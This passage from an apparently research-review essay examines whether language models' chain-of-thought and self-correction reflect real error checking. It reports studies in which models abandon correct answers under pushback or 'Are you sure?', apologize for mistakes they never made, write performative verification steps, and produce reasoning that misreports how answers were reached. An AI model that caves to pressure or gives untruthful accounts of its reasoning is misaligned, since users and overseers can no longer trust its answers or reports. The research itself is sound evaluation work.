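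Boppana and colleagues also tried stopping R1 as soon as the probe's confidence reached a set threshold, and taking the probe's prediction as the answer. On MMLU-Redux, a threshold of 95 per cent saved 68 per cent of the tokens and kept 97 per cent of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, which has harder questions, a threshold of 80 per cent saved half the tokens and also kept 97 per cent of the accuracy.

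Training can reduce performative reasoning. *Drop the Act* (2026) used a probe to select against it during reinforcement learning. On GSM8K, a model's reasoning became 19 per cent shorter while its accuracy rose by 5.2 points, which suggests that the missing text was mostly habit. On programming problems, performative reasoning fell from 0.267 to 0.076 on the paper's scale, but the model solved only 18.3 per cent of the problems in the final test, compared with 21.4 per cent for the ordinary version, so some of the missing text may have been useful.

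### Changes of direction in the reasoning

A chain-of-thought looks most like self-regulation where the model changes direction. Boppana and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to mark each step where R1 corrected itself, expressed a sudden realization or reconsidered something. They then separated out the 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux responses in which the probe's confidence was at least 90 per cent throughout.

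R1 changed direction 0.020 times per step in the confident responses and 0.045 times per step in the others. GPT-OSS showed a similar difference, with rates of 0.053 and 0.096. If R1 wrote "wait" at random, its two rates would be the same, so its changes of direction carry some information about its internal uncertainty.

The paper's abstract makes the much stronger claim that such changes occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large shifts in belief. If so, they should be nearly absent from the confident responses, but they were 44 per cent as frequent there as in the others. The confident responses were probably also answers to easier questions, so the same twofold difference could arise if the model tends to write "wait" on questions that look difficult. Comparing confident and unconfident attempts at the same question would help to rule this out.

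Timing within a response would be better evidence. A change of direction in the text should tend to come just before a shift in the probe's reading if the text regulates the model's work, but after the shift if the text only reflects a change that has already happened inside the model. Boppana and colleagues looked for shifts of at least 20 percentage points in the probability of the leading option and checked whether a change of direction occurred within ten steps.

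For R1, reconsiderations were about twice as common after a shift as at other times on MMLU-Redux, but not on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, changes of direction seemed to come before shifts on both sets, as we would expect if the text were guiding the model, but on MMLU-Redux they were also more common after shifts. The pattern changed substantially when the researchers used a different window or threshold, and they conclude that there is no consistent local relationship.

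One of R1's responses does look like self-regulation. R1 had to work out what a line of Python 3 code would output. It first favoured an answer that would be right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90 per cent as R1 went through the options. At step 38, R1 considered how the two versions differ, and both its text and the probe's reading then switched to another answer. But Boppana and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, and they didn't remove the remark about Python 3 to see whether R1 would still switch.

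*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) describes cases of the opposite, in which a model writes a step verifying its own work, ignores it and gives a wrong answer. Someone reading only the text would probably count the step as self-regulation.

### Text that continues after the answer stops changing

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, followed the reasoning of nine open-weight models step by step on seven benchmarks, including MATH-500, GPQA-Diamond and several sets of logic puzzles. The largest model had about 32 billion parameters. To read a model's answer before it was written, they used the logit lens, which converts the model's intermediate internal state into probabilities for the next token. They counted a model as committed to an answer when the correct answer's probability was above 0.3.

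At each step, the researchers compared this reading with whether the model had already written the correct answer. The two agree if the model is committed and has written the answer, or if neither is true. On average, the two agreed on 61.9 per cent of steps.

Li and colleagues then sorted 168,302 detected mismatches into five types. In 58.0 per cent of them, the probability of the answer had stopped changing, and the researchers interpret the text at those steps as reasoning that continues after the model has committed to an answer. In one logic puzzle, the probability was above 0.8 from the first step, but the model continued for more than 30 steps, including one that began "Let me verify by tracing the path".

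They tested whether these settled steps mattered by replacing the text of one with an equally long passage from an answer to a different question. Over 1,733 cases, accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no change. Replacing another step in the same response lowered accuracy by about two points. The settled steps therefore mattered less than other steps, but the difference was small because changing any single step did little harm. On PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles with invented words, however, replacing a settled step lowered accuracy by 8.8 points.

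A truncation test also gave different results on different benchmarks. Li and colleagues cut the reasoning either at a settled step or one or two steps away, then compared the results. On two sets of puzzles, one about ordering objects and one about tracking them, accuracy was about eight points higher when they cut at the settled step. On MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond, it made no difference where they cut. They conclude that the text after the model commits to an answer is mostly padding when the answer is simple and comes early, but that cutting can remove useful work when the model is still calculating.

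### What the internal reading can miss

The logit lens shows how ready a model is to state the correct answer, which isn't always the same as whether it has worked the answer out. In one mathematics problem, a Qwen model had to find the minimum value of an expression. When it had derived an inequality showing that the value is at least 16, the probability of the correct answer was still 0.00. The probability jumped to 1.00 at the next step, when the model wrote "Therefore, the minimum value is 16", although it had already written out the important reasoning.

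Because Li and colleagues tracked only the correct answer, a model that had firmly settled on a wrong one would look uncommitted. Answers that take several tokens to write are also harder to detect with the logit lens. A second method, Patchscopes, which uses the model to interpret its own internal states, detected the answer in about a quarter of steps where the logit lens did not. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the logit lens is conservative, but it also means their estimate of when a model commits can be late.

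The scores for individual models are another reason for caution. On MMLU-Pro, a harder set of exam questions, agreement was about 90 per cent for the Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, but 19 per cent for the one with 14 billion. It is hard to see why the timing of a model's reasoning would change so much in the middle of a series and then change back. The method may be responding to differences in how the models represent or format their answers.

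Li and colleagues' definition of a settled step also has a problem. They count a step as settled if the reading and the text disagree and the answer's probability changes by less than 0.02. Strictly applied, this would include a step where the model has already written the answer but the reading stays low. In Gemma 3 27B, every mismatch counted as settled because a technical feature of the model compresses the probabilities. Without that model, the overall figure falls only slightly, to 56.5 per cent.

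The definition also weakens their argument that these steps aren't real checks. The model's answer didn't change during any of the 1,704 settled steps they examined, whereas real checking should sometimes lead to a revision. But they had selected those steps because the probability hardly moved. A check that found a mistake and changed the answer would have moved the probability, so the definition would have excluded that check.

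### Use, truthfulness and regulation

Researchers often describe reasoning as "faithful" or "unfaithful", but these words can refer to different properties. The model may use its reasoning text, meaning that changing the text changes the answer. The text may accurately report the computation that produced the answer. Or the text may regulate the model's work.

Lanham and colleagues define faithful reasoning as reasoning that accurately represents the process behind the answer, but their edits test whether the model uses the written reasoning. They acknowledge that they had no independent way to see the model's internal process, and that reasoning written after a model has decided could still describe the decision accurately. Some later studies nevertheless define faithful reasoning as reasoning the model uses. One test in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), for example,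 classifies reasoning as faithful if replacing it with three dots changes the answer.

The cipher experiment shows how reasoning can have some of the three properties without the others. GPT-4 clearly used the letters it wrote, because when it had to write asterisks instead, it did no better than without reasoning. But its final answer didn't always match the letters. As Prabhakar and colleagues explain, a model can write S, T, A and Z on separate lines and then answer "STAY". The Z becomes a Y because the model tends to produce common words. That tendency doesn't appear in the written steps, so they aren't a truthful report of how the model got its answer.

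The switch to "STAY" might look like the model detecting and correcting its own error. To check, we can compare how often the final answer was right after wrong steps with how often it was wrong after correct ones. Prabhakar and colleagues counted both for a shift of four places, using 100 common words and 100 nonsense strings.

| What the message decoded to | Steps wrong, answer right | Steps right, answer wrong |
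|---|---|---|
| Common words | 34 | 7 |
| Nonsense strings | 1 | 14 |

Departing from the written steps helped far more often than it hurt with common words, but almost always hurt with nonsense strings. If GPT-4 had been detecting its own mistakes, it should have repaired some of them in the nonsense strings too, and left the correct steps alone. It seems to have changed results that looked unlikely, whether or not they were wrong. The written letters therefore pass the test of use but fail the tests of truthfulness and regulation.

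Chain-of-thought text can also be accurate and useful without regulating the model's reasoning. When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its steps for a system of equations, Brauer and colleagues could read each intermediate value from the model's internal state just before the model wrote it down. The steps seem to record the calculation accurately, but unless the model also checks them, they only store intermediate results.

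Regulation doesn't require a truthful report either. In 1971, Meichenbaum and Goodman trained impulsive children to tell themselves to go slowly. This instruction can change how a child solves a maze, even though it doesn't describe how the child is solving it. Evidence that a model's reasoning is an incomplete account of its computation is therefore not evidence that the reasoning fails to regulate the model's behavior.

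An unchanged answer also doesn't show that the model failed to check its work, since a real check that finds no error leaves the answer as it was. Testing whether the model is checking requires inserting an error into its reasoning and seeing whether it catches it.

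## Asking for a check: does the model find errors or obey the request?

The easiest way to get a model to check its work is to ask it to. Its first answers already contain some mistakes, so the experimenter doesn't need to insert any. A common wording is "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", and it is the clearest case of the prompt paradox because it presupposes that there are problems. A model that reports a problem and changes its answer may have found a mistake, or it may have written what the request called for. (Models sometimes correct mistakes without being asked, as *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found.)

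A model that finds errors when asked to check its work should change its wrong answers and keep its right ones, so the test should give both equal weight.

### Reviews that made answers worse

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 this request after each first answer, then told the models to improve the answer "based on the problems you found".

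In one problem, Terry eats two yogurts a day, and four yogurts cost $5. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that he spends $75 over 30 days. When asked to find problems, it wrote that it had made a mistake, worked out the same cost of $2.50 a day, but multiplied it by 15 instead of 30 and arrived at $37.50. In another problem, GPT-3.5 had correctly counted 260 sheep. It apologized for "the mistake in my previous response", did the same sum again, got the same answer and reported no problems. There had been no mistake, so the apology was compliance with the prompt.

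| Model and questions | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

GPT-3.5 kept 74.7 per cent of its GSM8K answers through both reviews. It changed its answers to about 334 of the benchmark's 1,319 problems, more often from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and ended with about 16 fewer right answers.

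The damage was much greater on CommonSenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday knowledge. Huang and colleagues suggest that its wrong options often look somewhat relevant, so a model asked to find problems with its answer may switch to one of them. GPT-3.5 first answered that a fencing thrust with a sharp sword causes a puncture wound. On review, it wrote that fencers normally use blunted swords and changed its answer to "competition".

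Earlier studies had reported gains from the same procedure, but the researchers had used the correct answers to decide when to stop. With that help, GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA rose from 75.8 to 89.7 per cent. The researchers, instead of the model, had decided whether there was an error, which is the step that matters most for self-regulation.

A request for a check can also contain information that the first prompt left out. In one earlier study, a model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given words. The first prompt didn't make clear that it had to use all of them, but the review prompt included a question about which ones were missing. When Huang and colleagues stated the requirement at the start, the model used 81.8 per cent of the words before the review and 75.1 per cent after it.

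The presupposed error can't fully explain the damage. Huang and colleagues told two other models to assume that the answer "could be either correct or incorrect". GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K still fell from 91.5 to 88.0 per cent, and Llama-2's fell from 62.0 to 43.5 per cent. Asking a model to check its answer may itself imply that the answer was wrong.

### Three wordings compared

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, compared three sets of prompts. The loaded set was the one Huang and colleagues had used. The second set asked whether the answer was correct and, if not, where the logic went wrong. The neutral set asked the model to verify whether it had given "the most appropriate answer" and then answer the original question. It avoided words such as "problems", "incorrect" and "improve".

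| Model and questions | First answer | Loaded | Less loaded | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.9% | 66.3% | 72.6% | 76.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CommonSenseQA | 75.2% | 62.7% | 73.3% | 75.3% |
| Mistral-7B, CommonSenseQA | 66.0% | 66.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| GPT-3.5, sports scenarios | 83.3% | 50.8% | 68.0% | 88.8% |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 77.6% | 78.2% | 78.2% | 77.9% |

The harm from the loaded wording depended on the model and the task. On the sports questions, which ask whether a scenario is plausible, it lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy to about chance. On GSM8K it did not harm the same model, which changed 9 right answers to wrong ones and corrected 17 wrong answers. Mistral-7B was hardly affected on either benchmark. Liu and colleagues say they can't yet explain or predict which combinations of model and task the wording harms.

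The size of the effect also varies between studies. With the same loaded wording, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA fell to 38.1 per cent in the first study but only to 66.3 per cent in the second. Liu and colleagues had removed the randomness from the model's choice of words, but restoring it to the first study's level made little difference to this result.

They conclude that models can correct themselves when the wording is fair. Their results support the weaker claim that fair wording prevents most of the damage. After the neutral request, GPT-3.5 corrected 12 of its wrong answers on CommonSenseQA and changed 11 right ones to wrong ones, for a net gain of one question out of 1,221.

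### Keeping right answers and repairing wrong ones

A single accuracy figure combines two abilities. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, measure them separately. The confidence level, or CL, is the chance that a right answer is still right after the check. The critique score, or CS, is the chance that a wrong answer becomes right. Together with the old accuracy, they determine the new one:

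new accuracy = old accuracy × CL + (1 − old accuracy) × CS

Suppose a model gets 75 of 100 questions right, with a CL of 0.90 and a CS of 0.20. When asked to check its answers, it keeps on average 67.5 of the 75 right ones and corrects 5 of the 25 wrong ones, so its accuracy falls to 72.5 per cent. A second check at the same rates lowers accuracy to 0.725 × 0.90 + 0.275 × 0.20, or about 70.8 per cent.

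Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, calculated the accuracy that repeated checks approach. Accuracy stops changing when a check spoils as many answers as it repairs, which happens at CS / (1 − CL + CS). In the example, this is 0.20 / 0.30, or 66.7 per cent. Each check multiplies the distance from that level by CL − CS, here 0.7. A model with the same CL and CS that started at 50 per cent would rise towards 66.7 per cent, so its checks would appear to work.

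The calculation assumes that CL and CS stay constant across rounds and that the model sees only its latest answer. CL could rise over time, because the correct answers a model changes most easily would be lost in the early rounds. But in tests of eight models over five rounds, the predicted curves closely matched the measured ones.

The formula explains why a check can lower the score of a strong model and raise that of a weaker one. On GSM8K, GPT-4 Turbo had a CL of 0.968 and a CS of 0.239, which gives a limit of about 88 per cent. Its accuracy started above that limit, at 93.6 per cent, and fell to 92.1. Llama-3-8B started below its limit of about 84 per cent, so its accuracy rose from 71.0 to 78.1. GPT-4 Turbo was still seven times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to change a right one to a wrong one, so a fall in accuracy doesn't prove that a model can't detect its errors.

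Suppose a model starts at 75 per cent accuracy on five-option questions and complies blindly, taking the request to check as a cue to change a random fifth of its answers. It changes 20 per cent of its right answers, so CL is 0.80. It also changes 20 per cent of its wrong answers, but only a quarter of those changes land on the right option, so CS is 0.05. One check lowers accuracy to 61.25 per cent, and repeated checks bring it down towards 0.05 / 0.25, or 20 per cent, the accuracy of random guessing.

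### Newer models

Newer models vary just as much. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) asked four models 200 reasoning and mathematics questions and followed each answer with "Are you sure?" GPT-5.2 went from 133 right answers to 67. It gave up 72 right answers and corrected 6 wrong ones, for a CL of 0.46 and a CS of 0.09. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at almost the same level but went from 131 to 132, and Gemini 3 Pro went from 169 to 174. The follow-up question doesn't state that there is an error, but people often ask it when they suspect one.

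*Who Flips?* (2026) tested seven frontier models with counter-arguments and found large differences in how often they gave up right answers, even between models with similar accuracy. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), two small models gave up about 42 per cent of their right answers under pushback, but moved from a wrong answer to the right one only about 13 per cent of the time.

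The best results come from tasks where an answer is easy to verify. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) used logic problems that list conditions, such as "A is true or B is false", and ask for values that satisfy all of them. Such values can be hard to find but are easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 177 of 234 problems at first. After the check, it kept all 177 correct answers and fixed 42 of the other 57.

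Compliance can't explain why the model changed none of its 177 right answers to wrong ones. The model also wasn't just making a second attempt, which would probably have made some of those answers wrong. However, the request told the model to go through the conditions one by one, which the first prompt hadn't done, so the model may not have checked this way without being told to.

The same model did much worse where it had less to check against. On 200 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, it gave up 17 of its 22 right answers and corrected 22 of its 178 wrong ones. Its accuracy rose from 11.0 to 13.5 per cent, but many of the 22 corrections may have been lucky guesses. In the word game Codenames, where a player gives a one-word clue to several target words, it changed 98.7 per cent of its clues when asked to reconsider, and its score fell.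 The instructions allowed it to keep a clue, so this looks more like compliance with the suggestion to revise than a judgment about each clue.

In another benchmark, Stav and colleagues found that checking helped more on tasks whose answers were easier to verify (a correlation of 0.65 across 23 kinds of task). Two other language models rated how easy the answers were to verify, so the ratings are only approximate.

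Some answers would change even without a challenge, because a model doesn't always give the same answer twice. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, controlled for this in tests of eleven frontier models. They replayed each conversation with and without the user's challenge, asked for a new answer both times, and subtracted the rate of changed answers without the challenge from the rate with it.

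On 240 short moral cases, GPT-5-mini's rate of changing its answer rose by 38.1 percentage points when the user stated the opposite opinion, but by only 4.7 when the user mildly questioned the answer. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13.1 and 21.7 points. So a model's tendency to give way to one kind of request is a poor guide to how it will respond to another. Counting changed answers also doesn't show whether the changes were corrections. On arithmetic, one model reworked the problem under pressure and corrected itself, while another dropped right answers without any written working.

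### Detecting errors and being willing to revise

A request can make a model revise more answers without making it any better at finding errors. Signal detection theory, from psychology, measures these two effects separately. When a model checks its answers, a hit is a wrong answer that it revises, and a false alarm is a right answer that it revises. Sensitivity is how well the model tells wrong answers from right ones, and the criterion is how much evidence of an error it needs before it revises. If a request only lowers the criterion, hits and false alarms will both increase, but sensitivity will stay the same.

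Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas. If H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

Here d′ is the sensitivity and c is the criterion. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 10 per cent becomes −1.28. A d′ of zero means the model revises right and wrong answers equally often.

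A hypothetical model revises 30 per cent of its wrong answers and 10 per cent of its right ones after a neutral request. After a loaded request, it revises 59 per cent of the wrong answers and 30 per cent of the right ones.

| Request | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | −0.52 | −1.28 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Loaded | 0.23 | −0.52 | 0.75 | 0.15 |

The loaded request nearly doubled the number of errors the model revised, but it only made the model more willing to revise. The model's sensitivity, meaning its ability to tell wrong answers from right ones, was practically unchanged. If the questions had two possible answers and the model started at 75 per cent accuracy, the neutral check would leave its accuracy unchanged and the loaded one would lower it to about 67 per cent.

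CS can differ from the hit rate because a model can replace one wrong answer with another. Liu and colleagues published counts that include these changes. Yang and colleagues also tested Llama-3-8B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where every revision of a wrong answer makes it right. These data are enough to calculate the real rates of revision for both studies.

| Model, questions and request | Wrong answers revised | Right answers revised | d′ |
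|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K, neutral | 19% | 1.8% | 1.22 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K, loaded | 39% | 7.6% | 1.16 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA, neutral | 10% | 1.2% | 0.97 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA, loaded | 26% | 16% | 0.33 |
| Llama-3-8B, BoolQ, question repeated | 30% | 14% | 0.55 |
| Llama-3-8B, BoolQ, urged to be confident | 9% | 4% | 0.42 |
| Llama-3-8B, BoolQ, told to find errors | 62% | 45% | 0.43 |

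Mistral-7B behaved much like the invented model. The loaded request made it more likely to revise, but it still distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones about as well. GPT-3.5 lost most of its ability to tell them apart. Compared with the neutral request, the loaded one led it to revise an extra 15 per cent of its right answers and an extra 16 per cent of its wrong ones. The extra revisions were therefore almost unrelated to whether the answer was wrong, as blind compliance predicts.

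Yang and colleagues' BoolQ results include a useful control, a basic condition that repeated the question without mentioning errors. It gave a d′ of 0.55. Telling the model to find errors produced far more revisions but a slightly lower d′. So a d′ above zero doesn't prove that a model has checked anything. Wrong answers tend to come on questions where a model is unsure, and its answers to those questions are more likely to change when the question is repeated. A study of requested checking needs to show a higher d′ than repetition alone produces.

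These calculations assume that the evidence of an error is a single quantity that follows one normal curve for right answers and another, with the same spread, for wrong ones. If the spreads differ, d′ can change when only the criterion has moved, which might account for part of GPT-3.5's drop. The calculations also assume that the model revises an answer because the evidence passes the criterion, and not for some unrelated reason. Combining easy and hard questions can also distort d′.

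An experimenter can test some of this. *Represented but misread* (2026) asked models to tell AI-written texts from human ones. It varied the order of the two options and told the models that 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the texts were by AI. Both changes should affect the criterion but not the sensitivity (d′). A study of checking could tell models that 20 or 80 per cent of the answers contain an error and see whether d′ stays the same.

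After the neutral request, GPT-3.5 revised none of its 1,024 right answers on GSM8K. Because z of zero is minus infinity, d′ then has no finite value. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends adding one half to the number of revisions and one to the number of answers. With this correction, d′ is about 1.57 for the neutral request, compared with 1.32 for the loaded request. The paper is about people checking AI-assisted work. It warns that a test that scores only hits rewards suspicion, and it recommends placing true but surprising statements next to the errors, which would work equally well for models.

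Dong and colleagues provide direct evidence that a language model's criterion can move separately from its sensitivity. They asked models whether a certain tool would help in a given situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. Adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal activations made it more likely to answer yes. They then trained four models to imitate the versions altered in this way, which shifted the criterion without a significant change in sensitivity. The task was not self-checking, but the result shows that a model can become more likely to act without getting better at judging when it should.

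### Requests to be more moral

Some requests for self-correction name the quality the model should add. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied how such requests work in six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In one request, they told the model to revise a text to be "clear, respectful, and non-toxic". In other requests they asked for the opposite, and in a control request they asked only for a more concise text.

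The requests worked in both directions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average toxicity of Qwen2.5-7B's texts fell from 0.57 to 0.19 when the researchers asked for less. When they asked for more in texts with harmless openings, it rose from 0.02 to 0.78. In a similar test, the model first described what a person might do in a given situation. A request to respect social norms raised the average moral score of these actions from 0.87 to 0.99, and a request to violate them lowered it from 0.88 to 0.09.

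Lee and colleagues then measured the shift that the request produced, which is the difference between a model's average activations while it wrote the first text and while it wrote the revision. This shift pointed in much the same direction as the difference between the model's activations for toxic and non-toxic texts. The control request produced a weaker match. When the researchers added the shift to a model's activations without asking for a revision, the model's first text was less toxic. In all six models, this reduced toxicity more than the request had.

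This is good evidence that moral self-correction of this kind is compliance. The request pushes the model's writing towards whatever quality it names, and the same process makes the text worse if that quality is bad. The model doesn't have to notice a fault, since adding the shift had the same effect when there was no earlier text to correct. Finding an internal mechanism would not by itself be evidence of compliance, because a real check must also have one.

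The finding doesn't carry over directly to mathematics. A request to be respectful describes the desired result, but a request to find problems in a sum doesn't give the correct total. A general shift in activations might make a model more likely to revise its sums, but it couldn't identify which ones are wrong. Even for moral revision, the study doesn't measure false alarms. Lee and colleagues used toxic openings to test the request for less toxic text, so we don't know how often the models would have rewritten text that was already harmless.

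## Planting an error without asking for a check

An experimenter can test whether a model checks its work without being asked by planting an error. She gives the model a problem, writes the first part of its reply with a wrong step in it, and lets the model continue without mentioning the mistake. A model that checks only on request will build on the wrong step, while one that tracks its own work should go back and repair it.

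A model that doesn't correct the planted error may not have been checking its reply, or it may lack the knowledge to recognize the error. To tell these apart, the experimenter also puts the same error in the user's message. If the model corrects it there but not in its own reply, it had the knowledge and didn't use it.

### The same mistake in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) ran both versions of this test on 14 non-reasoning models. The simplest problems used questions like what one plus one is, with the planted text "The answer is 3." In Tsui's example, when this sentence was in the model's own reply, the model ended its turn without adding anything. When the sentence followed the question in the user's message, the model replied that it was wrong and that the answer is 2.

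Tsui used three sets of errors. The first contains errors on trivial questions like this one. For the second, GPT-4.1 added a mistake to solutions of GSM8K problems and carried it through to a wrong answer. The third contains real mistakes that language models, not necessarily the ones tested, made on harder mathematics problems.

| Planted errors | Right answers, error in the user's message | Right answers, error in the model's own text |
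|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions (286) | 91.0% | 49.9% |
| GSM8K problems (1,313) | 88.1% | 18.3% |
| Harder mathematics (448) | 62.0% | 20.0% |

Tsui calls the gap the self-correction blind spot and calculates it for each model as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's text / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Llama-3.1-8B, for example, solved 1.9 per cent of the GSM8K problems when the error was in its own text and 65.2 per cent when it was in the user's message. Its blind spot was therefore 1 − 0.019 / 0.652, or 97.1 per cent. The average blind spot across all models and datasets was 64.5 per cent.

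The models varied widely around that average. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6 per cent of the errors in its own text, while Qwen3-14B, with its reasoning mode off, corrected 0.4 per cent. The ratio can make a small gap look large. Llama-3.1-8B had a blind spot of 89 per cent on the harder mathematics, but it solved only 18 per cent of those problems even when the error was in the user's message.

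Putting the error in the user's message also tests more than knowledge. A question followed by an answer from a user seems to imply a request to check the answer. A reply that already ends with "The answer is 3" looks finished, so the most likely continuation is to stop. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of who wrote the error from the effect of whose turn it is to write. Some of the blind spot may therefore come from the effect of an implied request, which is the subject of the prompt paradox.

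### More correction in another study

Silver, Sun and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. They had each model write the first 100 tokens of a solution, then had Llama 3.1 405B alter one number, operation or phrase. The original model continued from the altered text as if it had written all of it. The prompt asked for the reasoning and a final answer, but not for a check.

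| Model | GSM8K, unaltered | GSM8K, after the alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% |
| QwQ 32B Preview (reasoning model) | 95.2% | 66.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 96.4% | 89.3% |

In one problem, a worker's overtime rate is 1.2 times her normal pay, and the planted error changed this to 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B's continuation cited the 1.2 in the problem and then redid the calculation. Silver and colleagues describe such self-correction as robust, but that description fits R1 much better than the smaller models. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) also reports that planted mathematical errors affected smaller models most, and that GPT-4o-mini kept using a wrong value without flagging it.

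The two studies differ more in their conclusions than in their figures. Both tested two of the same ordinary models with an error planted in the model's own text. Llama 3.3 70B solved 27.5 per cent of Tsui's GSM8K problems and 43.1 per cent of Silver's. Qwen 2.5 72B solved 58.0 and 41.8 per cent, so it did better in Tsui's study, which reached the more pessimistic conclusion. Such figures look low to Tsui, who compares them with how well models do when the error is in the user's message, but high to Silver and colleagues, who compare them with the belief that ordinary models hardly correct themselves at all.

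The planted errors also differ. Many of Silver's contradict the problem itself, as the overtime rate does, so a model can find them by rereading the question. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that these errors may be relatively easy to detect. They also come early, with most of the solution still to write, while Tsui's examples end with a wrong answer and leave the model little reason to continue. An experimenter could measure the effect of position by planting the same error at several points. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) uses a similar design, disturbing a reasoning model's own chain-of-thought at fixed points and sampling several continuations from each.

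Who wrote the surrounding text probably matters less for ordinary models. Llama 3.3 70B did about as well continuing another model's altered solution (46.4 per cent) as its own, but QwQ fell from 66.4 per cent on its own to 24.0 per cent on another model's. Silver and colleagues found that QwQ often didn't start its usual self-questioning when the text was in an unfamiliar style, which suggests that its checking depends partly on style.

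Both studies score the final answer, which can be right without any visible correction. In one of Silver's problems, a carton holds 15 servings of ice cream, and the alteration changed this to 20. Two models divided by 15 anyway and never mentioned the 20. As in Lanham and colleagues' corruption test, they may have ignored the altered line instead of catching the mistake. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) controls for this by hiding the question when the model writes its final answer. A model that had only ignored the error would then have only the faulty reasoning to work from.

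### Planted errors and natural ones

Models may have much more trouble catching their own mistakes than mistakes somebody else inserts. Tsui collected errors that three small Qwen and Llama models had made and left uncorrected, then showed each model its own errors in the user's message. The models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of these errors, depending on the model and the set of problems.

The blind-spot formula doesn't work here because Tsui selected errors that the models didn't correct, so accuracy in the model's own text is zero by definition. In the user's message, Llama-3.1-8B recovered from 65.2 per cent of the planted GSM8K errors, but from only 9.9 per cent of its own errors on one collection of mathematics problems. Leaving out the hardest competition problems raised the second figure only to 12.4 per cent.

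Tsui treats these figures as a lower bound on how many natural errors a model has the knowledge to catch. A few of the catches may be luckier second attempts. The model may have lacked the knowledge to catch the other errors, roughly nine in ten, so the average blind spot of 64.5 per cent can't be read as the share of everyday mistakes that a model could fix if it checked.

*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training on planted errors helps models with natural ones. The researchers trained three small models on worked solutions to four-digit multiplications and 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the solutions contained planted errors, each followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. They then cut off new solutions just after an error and checked whether the model recognized it.

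| Model and task | Planted errors recognized | Natural errors recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

The planted errors were realistic. For multiplication, Wu and colleagues had modelled them on mistakes that trained models made, and when they drew 10,000 planted errors for each natural one, the exact natural error turned up more than 95 per cent of the time. The difference seems to lie in where an error occurs. A planted error lands at a random step, which the model could often have got right, whereas a natural error occurs at a step where the model rated the wrong result most likely, and it may do so again when it rechecks.

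Some of the failed corrections fit this explanation. In multiplication, Qwen2.5 corrected 99 per cent of planted errors but 40 per cent of natural ones. It repeated the original mistake in a quarter of its failures on natural errors. A model can therefore flag an error, as self-regulation requires, and still repeat it. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) suggests that this problem gets worse as models get stronger, because they make fewer shallow mistakes and their remaining mistakes are harder to correct.

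### Why errors in the model's own turn go uncorrected

The label that marks a passage as the user's or the model's seems to directly affect whether the model corrects errors in it. Tsui recorded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B at the end of each planted error, once with the error in the model's text and once with it in the user's message. The average difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction in the model's internal state. Tsui then left the error in the model's own text but shifted the activations along this direction, towards those recorded for the user's message.

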